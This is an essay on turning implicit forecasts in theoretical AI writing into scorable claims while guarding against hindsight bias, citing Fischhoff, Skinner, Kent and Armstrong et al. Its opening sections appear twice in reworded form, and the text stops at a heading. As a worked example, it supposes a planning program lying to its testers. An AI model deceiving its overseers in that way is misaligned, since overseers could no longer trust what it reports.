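# How to Reconstruct the Implicit Forecasts in Theoretical Writing about AI Without Hindsight Bias

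## What an implicit forecast is and how hindsight distorts the search for one

An implicit forecast is an expectation about the future that a text's argument implies but the text does not state as a prediction. Writing about artificial intelligence (AI) contains many of them. For decades philosophers, computer scientists and independent researchers argued about what thinking machines could do and what might go wrong with them, and most of them left out dates and probabilities. AI systems have improved very quickly since 2022, and both the writers and their critics now cite these texts as having come true or having failed. Checking such a claim means working out what the writer had committed to before anyone knew the outcome. This is hard because the texts are often vague and the person rereading them already knows what happened.

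Here is an invented sentence of the kind these essays contain: "Machines that can plan will learn to deceive us."

The sentence could be a categorical claim, with no condition attached, that planning machines are coming and will deceive people. It could also be a conditional claim that if anyone builds a machine that can plan, it will learn to deceive. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build such a machine could accept the conditional claim without contradiction. Or the sentence may not be a forecast at all, since English also uses "will" for timeless truths, as in "oil will float on water". Perhaps the author only meant that deception is a useful tactic for anything whose goals differ from its overseers' goals, and had no view on whether real machines would discover it.

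Suppose that fifteen years later engineers catch a planning program lying to its testers. An admirer will say that the author predicted this, while a sceptic will say that the author was describing an ideal planner, which this program is not. The sentence alone isn't enough to decide who is right.

To settle it, a reader first has to turn the sentence into a scorable commitment, a claim drawn from a text that is precise enough for observation to support or contradict it. The invented sentence is still too vague about how well the machine must plan, what counts as deceiving, and by when the prediction should come true. On the conditional reading, the claim also has an antecedent, or condition, which is that someone builds a machine that can plan. Nobody can score the claim until that happens.

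Each commitment then gets one of four verdicts. If planning machines arrive and deceive people, the conditional claim is *borne out*. If they arrive and don't deceive people, it is *contradicted*. If nobody has built one by the scoring date, it is *not yet testable*. If the author was only making a point about tactics, the verdict is *silent*, meaning the text implied nothing either way.

A claim can be borne out and still earn its author very little. Poker programs bluff, and a reader who thought the whole essay was nonsense could still have expected that some machine would one day mislead somebody. The probability that an informed contemporary who rejected the essay would have given the outcome is the baseline. If the baseline was already 90 per cent, being right is cheap. If it was 5 per cent, being right is impressive. (The next section does the arithmetic.)

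So scoring an essay requires estimating how likely its author's argument made the outcome and how likely everyone else thought it was. But the person making both estimates already knows the outcome.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff started research on it with experiments he published in 1975, in a paper later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

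Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but fought bravely on their own ground, while the British commanders were used to the plains and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group of students read only this passage. Four other groups read it with an added sentence that reported one of four possible endings as the true one, so three of these groups were told a false ending. All the students then estimated, in the light of the passage, how probable each ending had been.

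| Ending | Mean probability from students who read only the passage | Mean probability from students who read that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

There were about twenty students in each group. Fischhoff ran the design six times, with four different events, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students gave the reported ending a higher probability. The average gain was 10.8 percentage points, which is more representative than the gain for the British victory, the largest of the 24. He also found that the less likely an ending had seemed, the more a report of it raised its probability. This is a problem for anyone rereading old essays about AI, because the outcomes people most want to credit or blame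 an author for are the ones that came as a surprise.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Someone who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown mixture should think blue more common than before. Similarly, a reader who sees a planning program lie may sensibly conclude that such programs are more prone to lying than anyone had thought. The mistake is to attribute that conclusion to an earlier observer, who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff's other two experiments studied this mistake.

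In one of them he gave 80 new students the passages with an ending attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They mostly could not, and on average they rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than students who really did not know it, although the effect was weak for the Gurkha passage, for no clear reason. In the other he asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high on average.

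That last task is nearly the same as estimating a baseline. A reader in 2026 who asks what an informed person in 2008 would have expected is guessing at the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and will tend to credit them with too much foresight. This hurts the essay's author, who gets no credit for predicting an outcome that "everyone expected." But the same reader will also tend to overstate how strongly the author's argument pointed to the outcome, which helps the author. Hindsight bias therefore has no fixed direction in these disputes, and a critic and an admirer can both have it and reach opposite conclusions.

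### Misremembered predictions

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), a report that became a journal article the following year, gives reason to doubt that the authors themselves could clear this up by telling us what they meant.

Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to put a probability on fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. They did not mention any later test. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the same students to recall their original probabilities and then mark which outcomes they believed had happened.

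About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, 57 per cent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hardly more than chance.

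The students' remembered forecasts made events look less surprising than their original forecasts had. One in ten of the outcomes that students had originally given no chance turned out, as far as they knew, to have happened. In the remembered forecasts, very few of the outcomes given less than a 30 per cent chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had never made a forecast to reconstruct the one they would have made, and these students erred in much the same way. Having stated a prediction therefore did little to protect memory from hindsight. A written record of the prediction does protect against it, provided that someone consults the record.

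An author who explains in 2026 what a 2008 essay was meant to predict is in the same position as these students, but after eighteen years instead of six months and with a reputation at stake. Hindsight can distort even an honest author's account, as it did those of the students, who had nothing to gain. The author's later testimony is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence is anything written before the outcome was known that shows how the text was meant or understood.

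The closest recent test of the memory effect is *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (Giroux, Derksen and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered study that asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to forecast cases and deaths in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, it showed them the real figures and asked them to recall their forecasts. The 175 people in the analysis recalled forecasts closer to the truth than the ones they had made, with an average shift of 0.60 of the standard deviation of the shifts. Because of a programming error, everyone saw the outcome for every question, so there were no control questions to show how much memory drifts when people don't see the outcome. The same people still rated the pandemic as something nobody could have foreseen, so an author can sincerely report having been surprised and still misremember the forecast.

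### How well the findings have held up

Fischhoff's own result, which concerns judging events rather than remembering forecasts, has replicated less reliably. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the open-science network FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending, this time with 890 people, and found a gap of d = 0.60 (d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and 0.5 is conventionally medium). FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives d = 0.40 for the same team's repeat of a related 1977 experiment, with 608 people.

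However, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12, with a reported interval of 0.07 to 0.37 that is so lopsided it may be a misprint. The other failed replication on FORRT's list, Pinto (2024), has such a similarly worded summary that the two may report the same data.

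A smaller study helps to explain why results might vary. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had 90 people judge short scenarios, sometimes with the actual outcome printed below and an instruction to ignore it. People who could see the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.9 per cent, and people who had never seen it gave it 49.8 per cent. That is a difference of d = 0.36, between the Brazilian figure and Chen's. Within minutes, Salmen and colleagues removed the outcome and asked the first group again. Their average fell to 49.2 per cent, although they must still have known what had happened.

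So people can still judge fairly when they know the outcome. Much seems to depend on whether the outcome is presented as the thing to be explained, as it nearly always is in a claim of vindication (a later statement, by the author or anyone else, that events proved a text right). In the same study, the 64 people who came back two weeks later mostly repeated the last answer they had given, whether or not it was biased. If that holds outside the laboratory, someone who has said in public that an essay predicted an event will go on reading the essay that way.

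The evidence generally supports a real but uneven effect, though students reading short vignettes differ greatly from experts rereading an essay they have argued over for years. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

### When the outcome changes what the words mean

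The psychologists' experiments measure the probabilities people assign to outcomes. Rereading an essay adds a problem of interpretation, because knowing the outcome can also change what the text seems to be about.

Fischhoff's data contain a hint of this. He asked his readers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the Gurkha passage had mattered to the result. The same line about officers learning caution after sharp reverses scored 4.28 from students who did not know the ending, 5.78 from those told the British had won and 4.11 from those told the Gurkhas had won. The same thing can happen to a passing remark in a thirty-page essay. Once a program has lied to its testers, the invented sentence about deception looks like the essay's thesis, and the twenty pages on something else look like padding.

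Quentin Skinner (1969), a historian of political thought, criticized a version of this error in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, calling it the "mythology of prolepsis". Prolepsis here means reading the later significance of an act or a text back into it as its meaning. One of his examples is Petrarch's climb of Mont Ventoux in the fourteenth century, which historians have treated as the opening of the Renaissance. That may explain why the climb matters to them, but it cannot describe what Petrarch was doing, because nobody can set out to open the Renaissance. Skinner concluded from such cases that no reading of what a person meant can be right if that person could never have been brought to accept it as a correct description.

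The rule also works quite well for forecasts. For any proposed commitment, one can ask whether the author would have agreed to it on the day of publication. Replies to critics and other essays from the same year often provide evidence. There may also be a rival reading, one that a competent reader held or could have held at the time. If contemporaries read the passage that way and the author did not correct them, the later reading is doubtful.

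One good objection to applying Skinner's rule strictly here is that testing an old claim is itself anachronistic. Checking whether Ptolemy's tables put Mars in the right place requires astronomy that Ptolemy did not have. In *Analytical Philosophy of History*, the philosopher Arthur Danto (1965) made the more general point that historians constantly describe events in terms of later ones. They write that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, for example, though nobody in 1618 could have known it would last thirty years. A history without such sentences would hardly be a history, and a scorer cannot score a forecast without knowing the outcome.

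I think the objection applies to scoring but not to interpretation, because we can determine what Ptolemy meant from his own writings before bringing in the modern position of Mars.

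## What an implicit forecast is and how hindsight distorts the search for one

An implicit forecast is an expectation about the future that a text's argument implies but the text does not state as a prediction. Writing about artificial intelligence (AI) contains many of them. For decades, philosophers, computer scientists and independent researchers argued about what thinking machines could do and what might go wrong with them, and most left out dates and probabilities. AI systems have improved very quickly since 2022, and both these writers and their critics now cite the implicit forecasts as having come true or failed. Checking such a claim means working out what the writer had committed to before anyone knew the outcome. This is hard because the texts are often vague and the person rereading them already knows what happened next.

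Here is an invented sentence of the kind these essays contain: "Machines that can plan will learn to deceive us."

One can read the sentence as a categorical, or unconditional, claim that people will build machines that can plan and that these machines will deceive people. One can also read it as a conditional claim that if anyone builds a machine that can plan, it will learn to deceive. Someone who thinks that nobody will ever build such a machine could accept this second claim without contradiction. Or the sentence may not be a forecast at all, since English also uses "will" for timeless truths, as in "oil will float on water." Perhaps the author meant only that deception is a useful tactic for anything whose goals differ from its overseers' goals, and had no view on whether real machines would discover it.

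Suppose that fifteen years later engineers catch a planning program lying to its testers. An admirer will say the author predicted this. A sceptic will say the author was describing an ideal planner, which this program is not. The sentence alone doesn't show who is right.

To settle it, a reader first has to turn the sentence into a scorable commitment, a claim drawn from a text and precise enough for observation to support or contradict. The invented sentence doesn't specify how well the machine must plan or what counts as deceiving, and it doesn't give a deadline. On the conditional reading, the claim also has an antecedent, the condition in a conditional claim. Here the antecedent is that someone builds a machine that can plan, and nobody can score the claim until that happens.

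Each commitment then gets one of four verdicts. The conditional claim is *borne out* if planning machines arrive and deceive people, *contradicted* if they arrive and stay honest, and *not yet testable* if nobody has built one by the date of scoring. If the author was only making a point about tactics, the verdict is *silent*, meaning the text implied nothing either way.

A claim can come true and still earn its author very little. Poker programs bluff, and a reader who thought the whole essay was nonsense could still have expected that some machine would one day mislead somebody. The probability that an informed contemporary who rejected the essay would have given the outcome is the baseline. If the baseline was already 90 per cent, being right is cheap. If it was 5 per cent, being right is impressive. (The next section does the arithmetic.)

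Scoring an essay requires estimating how likely the outcome was according to its argument and how likely everyone else thought it was at the time. Hindsight can bias both estimates because the person making them already knows the outcome.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the experiments that started research on this bias. A medical journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

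Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words about an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but fought bravely on their own ground, while the British commanders were used to the plains and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group of students read only this. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence that reported one of four possible endings as true, so three of these groups were given a false ending. Everyone then estimated, based on the passage, how probable each ending had been.

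| Ending | Mean probability from students who read only the passage | Mean probability from students who read that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

There were about twenty students in each group. Fischhoff ran the design six times, with four different events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students gave the reported ending a higher probability. The average gain was 10.8 percentage points, which is more representative than the British victory, the largest gain of the set. He also found that the less likely an ending had seemed, the more reporting it raised its probability. This is a problem for anyone rereading old essays about AI, because people most want to credit or blame an author for outcomes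 that surprised people.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Someone who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown mixture should think blue balls more common than before. Similarly, a reader who sees a planning program lie may sensibly conclude that such programs are more prone to lying than anybody had thought. The mistake is to attribute that conclusion to an earlier observer who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff's other two experiments studied this mistake.

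In one of them he gave 80 new students the passages with an ending attached and asked them to answer as if they did not know what happened. They mostly could not, and on average they rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than students who really did not know, although the effect was weaker for the Gurkha passage, for no clear reason. In the other he asked 94 students to guess what other students, ignorant of the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points too high on average.

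Estimating a baseline is almost the same as that guessing task. A reader in 2026 who asks what an informed person in 2008 would have expected is guessing the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and will tend to overestimate how much they foresaw. This hurts the essay's author, who gets no credit for predicting what "everyone expected." But the same reader will also tend to overstate how strongly the author's argument pointed to the outcome, which helps the author. Hindsight bias can therefore lead readers to judge the author too harshly or too generously.

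### Misremembered predictions

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975) gives reason to doubt that authors can settle what their own papers implicitly forecast.

Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. They did not mention any later test. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the same students to recall their original probabilities and then to mark which outcomes they believed had happened.

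About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, 57 per cent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they really had, which is hardly more than chance.

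The remembered forecasts contained fewer surprises than the originals. Of the outcomes that students had originally given no chance, one in ten had happened, as far as they knew. Of the outcomes they remembered giving less than a 30 per cent chance, very few had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth also tested students who had never made a forecast and had to reconstruct the one they would have made. These students erred in much the same way, so having once stated a prediction gave memory little protection. A written record of the forecast does protect against the error, provided that someone looks at it.

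An author who explains in 2026 what a 2008 essay predicted is in the same position as these students, except that eighteen years have passed instead of six months and the author's reputation is at stake. The students had nothing to gain, so an author's later testimony can be honest and still be weak evidence. The contemporaneous record is better evidence. It includes anything that people wrote before they knew the outcome and that shows how the author meant the text or how readers understood it.

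The closest recent test of the memory effect is *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (Giroux, Derksen and colleagues, 2022). In the summer of 2020, the researchers asked Canadians and Americans to forecast cases and deaths in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, they showed participants the real figures and asked them to recall their forecasts. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly fixed their plan before collecting data. The 175 people in the analysis recalled forecasts closer to the truth than the ones they had made, with a moderate effect size of 0.60. A programming error weakened the comparison by showing everybody the outcome for every question, which left no control questions to measure how much memory drifts when people don't see the outcome. The same people still rated the pandemic as largely unforeseeable, so an author can sincerely say "I was as surprised as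 anyone" and still misremember the forecast.

### How well the findings have held up

Fischhoff's own result, which concerns judging events rather than remembering forecasts, has replicated less consistently. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the online atlas of replication attempts maintained by the open-science network FORRT, lists one success and two failures.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending, with 890 people, and found a gap of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups, and 0.5 counts by convention as medium. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives d = 0.40 for the same team's repeat of a related 1977 experiment, with 608 people.

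By contrast, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome in a preregistered replication of the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 Brazilians. Pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12, though the printed interval of 0.07 to 0.37 is so lopsided that it may be a misprint. Pinto (2024), the other failed replication on FORRT's list, has a summary worded so similarly that the two may report the same data.

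A smaller study may help explain why results vary. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had 90 people judge short scenarios, sometimes with the actual outcome printed below and an instruction to ignore it. People gave the outcome an average probability of 58.9 per cent when it was on the page and 49.8 per cent when they had not yet seen it. The effect size, d = 0.36, falls between the Brazilian figure and Chen's. When the researchers removed the outcome and immediately asked for the same judgment again, the average fell to 49.2 per cent, although people still knew what had happened.

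So a reader who knows the outcome can still judge a text fairly. Much seems to depend on whether the outcome is presented as the thing to explain, as it is in a claim of vindication (a later statement, by the author or anyone else, that events proved a text right). But in the same study, the 64 people who came back two weeks later mostly stayed close to their last answer, whether or not it was biased. If that holds outside the laboratory, someone who has said in public that an essay predicted an event will keep reading the essay that way.

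Overall, the evidence supports a real but uneven effect, and students reading short vignettes are in a very different position from experts rereading an essay they have argued over for years. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help.

### When the outcome changes what the words mean

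The psychologists mostly measured probability judgments. When someone rereads an essay, knowing the outcome can also change what the text appears to be about.

Fischhoff's data offer a hint of this. He asked his readers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the Gurkha passage had mattered to the result. Students who did not know the ending gave the line about officers learning caution 4.28, while those who had read of a British victory gave the same line 5.78 and those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. The same thing can happen to a passing remark in a thirty-page essay. After a program has lied to its testers, a sentence about deception can look like the essay's thesis, and the twenty pages on something else can look like padding.

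Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, criticized a version of this error in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He called it the "mythology of prolepsis", which means reading the later significance of an act or a text back into it as its meaning. One of his examples is describing Petrarch's climb of Mont Ventoux in the fourteenth century as the opening of the Renaissance. That may explain why the climb matters to historians, but it cannot describe what Petrarch was doing, because he could not have intended to open the Renaissance. Skinner also argued that no account of what a person meant can be right if that person could never have come to accept it as correct.

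The rule also applies quite well to forecasts. For any proposed commitment, we can ask whether the author would have agreed to it on the day of publication. Replies to critics and other essays from the same year often provide evidence. There may also be a rival reading, a different interpretation that a competent reader held or could have held at the time. If contemporaries read the passage that way and the author did not correct them, the later reading is doubtful.

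There is a good objection to applying Skinner's rule strictly here. Testing an old claim is itself an anachronism, because the scorer has to know the outcome. Checking whether Ptolemy's tables put Mars in the right place, for example, requires astronomy that Ptolemy did not have. The philosopher Arthur Danto made a more general point in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), that historians constantly describe events in terms of later ones. They write that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, which nobody could have known at the time.

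The objection is right about scoring, but it does not excuse anachronism in interpretation. One can establish what Ptolemy meant from his own writings and only then bring in the modern figure for the position of Mars. Interpretation and scoring are harder to separate for AI essays. An author who wrote about "machines that can plan" in 2005 had never seen a chatbot write out a plan in English on request and never faced the question of whether it counts, so Skinner's rule does not settle it. A present-day reader has to decide whether the old phrase covers the new system, and the best that reader can do is state the choice openly and check whether the opposite choice would change the verdict.

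### Why this matters for writing about AI

Most people who have to take a view on AI, including legislators and journalists, cannot judge the technical arguments themselves, so they rely on authors who have been right before. But a track record is easy to judge only when the forecasts included dates and numbers, and few of the founding essays about AI gave them. Readers can check a forecast that machines will deceive their makers by 2015 once that year is over. When an author gives no date, admirers can wait indefinitely for an event that fits the forecast, and critics can make up a deadline and announce that it has passed.

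The difference that Fischhoff and Beyth found between events and non-events probably makes this worse. After a striking event, people go back to old essays to look for the sentence that matches it, but they have little reason to look for sentences that match no event. An author's apparent record then depends on what has been in the news, unless someone lists the commitments in an essay before checking which came true.

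Some of these writers know the literature on hindsight bias well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings several later sections score, described the Gurkha experiment in his 2007 blog post *Hindsight bias*. If Fischhoff is right about warnings, knowing about the bias gives little protection to Yudkowsky or his critics when they reread his old essays.

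## A procedure for turning an essay into claims that can be scored

Hindsight bias is worst when a reader decides what an essay meant after learning what happened. In the procedure below, the reader writes down these decisions in a fixed order and looks at the outcome only at the end.

1. Fix the text and its date.
2. List its claims.
3. Mark each claim as categorical or conditional, and write out the antecedent of each conditional claim.
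4. Turn words such as "could", "would" and "likely" into ranges of probability.
5. Collect the contemporaneous record and any rival readings.
6. Give each reading a weight, before looking at outcomes.
7. Set a baseline.
8. Choose the scoring date.
9. Look at the world and give a verdict.

Several of these steps adapt methods from *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which sorts predictions about AI into types, proposes ways to test them and tries these out on five famous cases. Its aim is to judge how far to trust such predictions. Judging how much credit or blame an author deserves is a different aim and sometimes calls for different methods.

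### Listing the claims

A text can have more than one date. The journal received Armstrong and colleagues' paper in March 2013 and put it online in April 2014, according to the publication record, and a free version is dated 20 May 2014. In a fast-moving field, an author may learn a lot between submission and publication. The scorer should use the version in which the disputed sentence first became public, and treat any revision as a new text with its own date.

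The next step is to list the claims. Armstrong and colleagues count any statement about future AI as a prediction if some observation could show it to be wrong. They sort these predictions into four types.

| Type | What it claims | An example from their paper |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | A milestone will arrive, often by a given date | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenario | If certain conditions hold, a certain outcome follows | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow |
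| Plan | If someone carries out a given plan, it will reach its goal | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce AI |
| Issue or metastatement | An approach has a problem, or the whole field has some feature | Nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology |

Timelines are normally categorical claims, while scenarios and plans are conditional. Most of the disputed essays about AI raise issues and make metastatements, which can be categorical or conditional. A claim about how AIs in general behave doesn't imply that anybody will ever build one, so the scorer has to check the rest of the essay to see whether the author also predicted that someone would.

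Listing claims in the author's own words keeps the scorer from grading the general impression that an essay leaves. One of the five cases is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers named several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen team could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if it worked on them together for a summer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal's predictions were very wrong, because all the tasks turned out to be much harder than the organisers had suggested. This may be a fair judgement of the document's overall confidence. But the organisers' claim was conditional, had a deadline and required an advance on only one problem. A scorer using their exact words would have to ask whether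 anyone made such an advance that summer.

### Writing out the conditions

Authors often don't state every condition their forecasts depend on. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that AI was impossible. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a human can see that the sentence is true, so no machine can match a human mind. Armstrong and colleagues point out that he was assuming, without saying so, that a real program on a real computer resembles an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its rules allow, rather than a fallible human who muddles through. Without this assumption, his argument gives no reason to think AI is impossible.

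The argument also sets no limit on what machines can do, so it is unclear what would count against it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore extracted a weaker claim, testable by observation, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs.

This usually makes a prediction safer and less informative. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued from the "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics that no single intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His argument still allows a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever face, so almost nothing about the future follows from it, even though it seems to rule out AI. A scorer would mark such a text "silent".

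For arguments that extend a trend, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. They applied this test to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which puts biological evolution and technology on a single accelerating curve. A few more meteor impacts, or a small industrial revolution in ancient Greece, would have changed the dates on that curve, so anyone who accepts the law has to deny that such accidents could have mattered much. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, did better on the test, since it is hard to think of a modern technological civilization in which it would have failed. They did find that it might depend on a free market.

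Hidden assumptions also make it easy to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues recall Schopenhauer's mocking advice to win arguments by stretching an opponent's claims and shrinking one's own. When a prediction turns out wrong, an admirer can claim that the author meant only ideal planners, and a critic can drop conditions that the author stated. The scorer can guard against both by adding an unstated assumption to the antecedent only if the argument fails without it, and only before looking at the outcome.

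### "Could", "would" and "likely"

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), explained how badly words can convey probabilities. Kent worked on the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies. In March 1951 one of these called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

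Kent and a colleague drew up a chart of what such words should mean.

| Expression | Probability | Range | Equivalents that Kent accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% | highly likely, virtually certain |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% | likely, we believe |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% | 50–50 |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% | unlikely, we doubt |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% | |

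Kent deliberately left "possible" off the chart. He reserved it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate, and he treated "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms. Under this rule, "a planning machine could deceive us" implies no odds, and only a proof that such deception is impossible would contradict it. But Kent admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a fairly low probability, anywhere below 20 to 40 per cent. He also noted that "could" may describe a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop such a radar". A scorer who finds "could" in an essay therefore usually has more than one reading to record.

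The chart doesn't include "would" either. In essays about AI it mostly marks a conditional claim, as in "such a machine would deceive us", and the condition may be several pages away. Taken literally, an unhedged "would" or "will" means the outcome is certain if the condition holds. Few essayists intend that, so "almost certain" is a reasonable default.

When a writer says "we believe it is likely", a mathematical reader might take "we believe" and "likely" as 75 per cent each and multiply them to get 56 per cent. Kent thought this was a mistake, because writers add "we believe" out of modesty, not to change the odds.

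Essayists writing about AI were not following Kent's chart, so the scorer can use it only as a default. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. If the author attached a number to the same claim in a talk or letter at the time, the scorer should use that number instead.

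### Which readings belong to the text

The next step is to collect the record and the competing interpretations. Armstrong and colleagues tell assessors to judge the prediction as written at the time and ignore the author's later justifications and clarifications. They apply this rule to Dreyfus, who later denied claiming that AI's achievements were impossible.

The rule is sound but slightly too strict. Knowledge of the outcome biases an author's testimony, so a clarification written a month after publication is good evidence even though it isn't part of the text. Later testimony that hurts the author may also deserve some weight, because an author who says "yes, I did mean that, and I was wrong" has no obvious reason to misremember that way.

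It is harder to decide how far a reading can stray from the text before it is no longer the author's claim. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, is a good test. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with written instructions for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. People outside receive answers as good as a Chinese speaker's, yet Searle understands none of them. He concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either. He allowed that a machine might behave exactly like a human being without understanding anything. Nothing a machine does could therefore contradict him, so the obvious verdict is that his argument is silent on what machines will do.

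Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the paper and the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people to design better AIs.
- Supporters of symbolic AI, the rule-and-logic approach that dominated in 1980, wrongly attribute understanding to simple programs and will not succeed with their approach.
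- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to produce AI than one that copies the functions of the mind.

They judged that the predictions about philosophy and symbolic AI had come true, citing the field's move away from symbolic methods. They thought it was too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components.

The prediction about symbolic AI is the most plausible one to attribute to Searle. He criticized the programs of his day, and he attacked the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. But the prediction depends on what "succeed" means. If it means building a machine that understands, Searle denied that programming alone could do it, but nobody can check this by watching the machine. If it means building a machine that performs well, he set no limit on what programming could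 achieve.

The prediction about philosophy is only that progress "may help", which by Kent's rule does not specify any odds. The decline of symbolic AI is also poor evidence for the prediction, since the field could have changed course for purely practical reasons.

Armstrong and colleagues had to add a premise to get the prediction about brain-like components, namely that simulating understanding is harder without having it. Searle's argument doesn't need this premise, which fits awkwardly with a thought experiment in which a program without understanding answers perfectly. The prediction is also ambiguous today, because artificial neural networks are loosely inspired by the brain but run as programs on digital chips. Readers could therefore disagree about whether the networks' success counts for or against it.

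One test is whether someone could accept every sentence of Searle's argument and deny the prediction without contradiction. This seems possible for all three predictions. Skinner's rule from the previous section gives a similar result, because when the paper was published Searle would probably have accepted little beyond the complaint about the programs of 1980. The predictions should therefore mostly be attributed to his interpreters.

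Armstrong and colleagues could reply that this doesn't matter, because they acknowledge that authors may disagree with the predictions extracted from their work, and they want to make philosophical writing about AI useful for forecasting. The method is reasonable for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone uses it to assign credit. They are inconsistent about credit themselves. They say that the decline of symbolic AI does not vindicate Searle's approach, but shortly afterwards cite the same decline as proof that two of the predictions were correct.

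### Fixing the weights before looking

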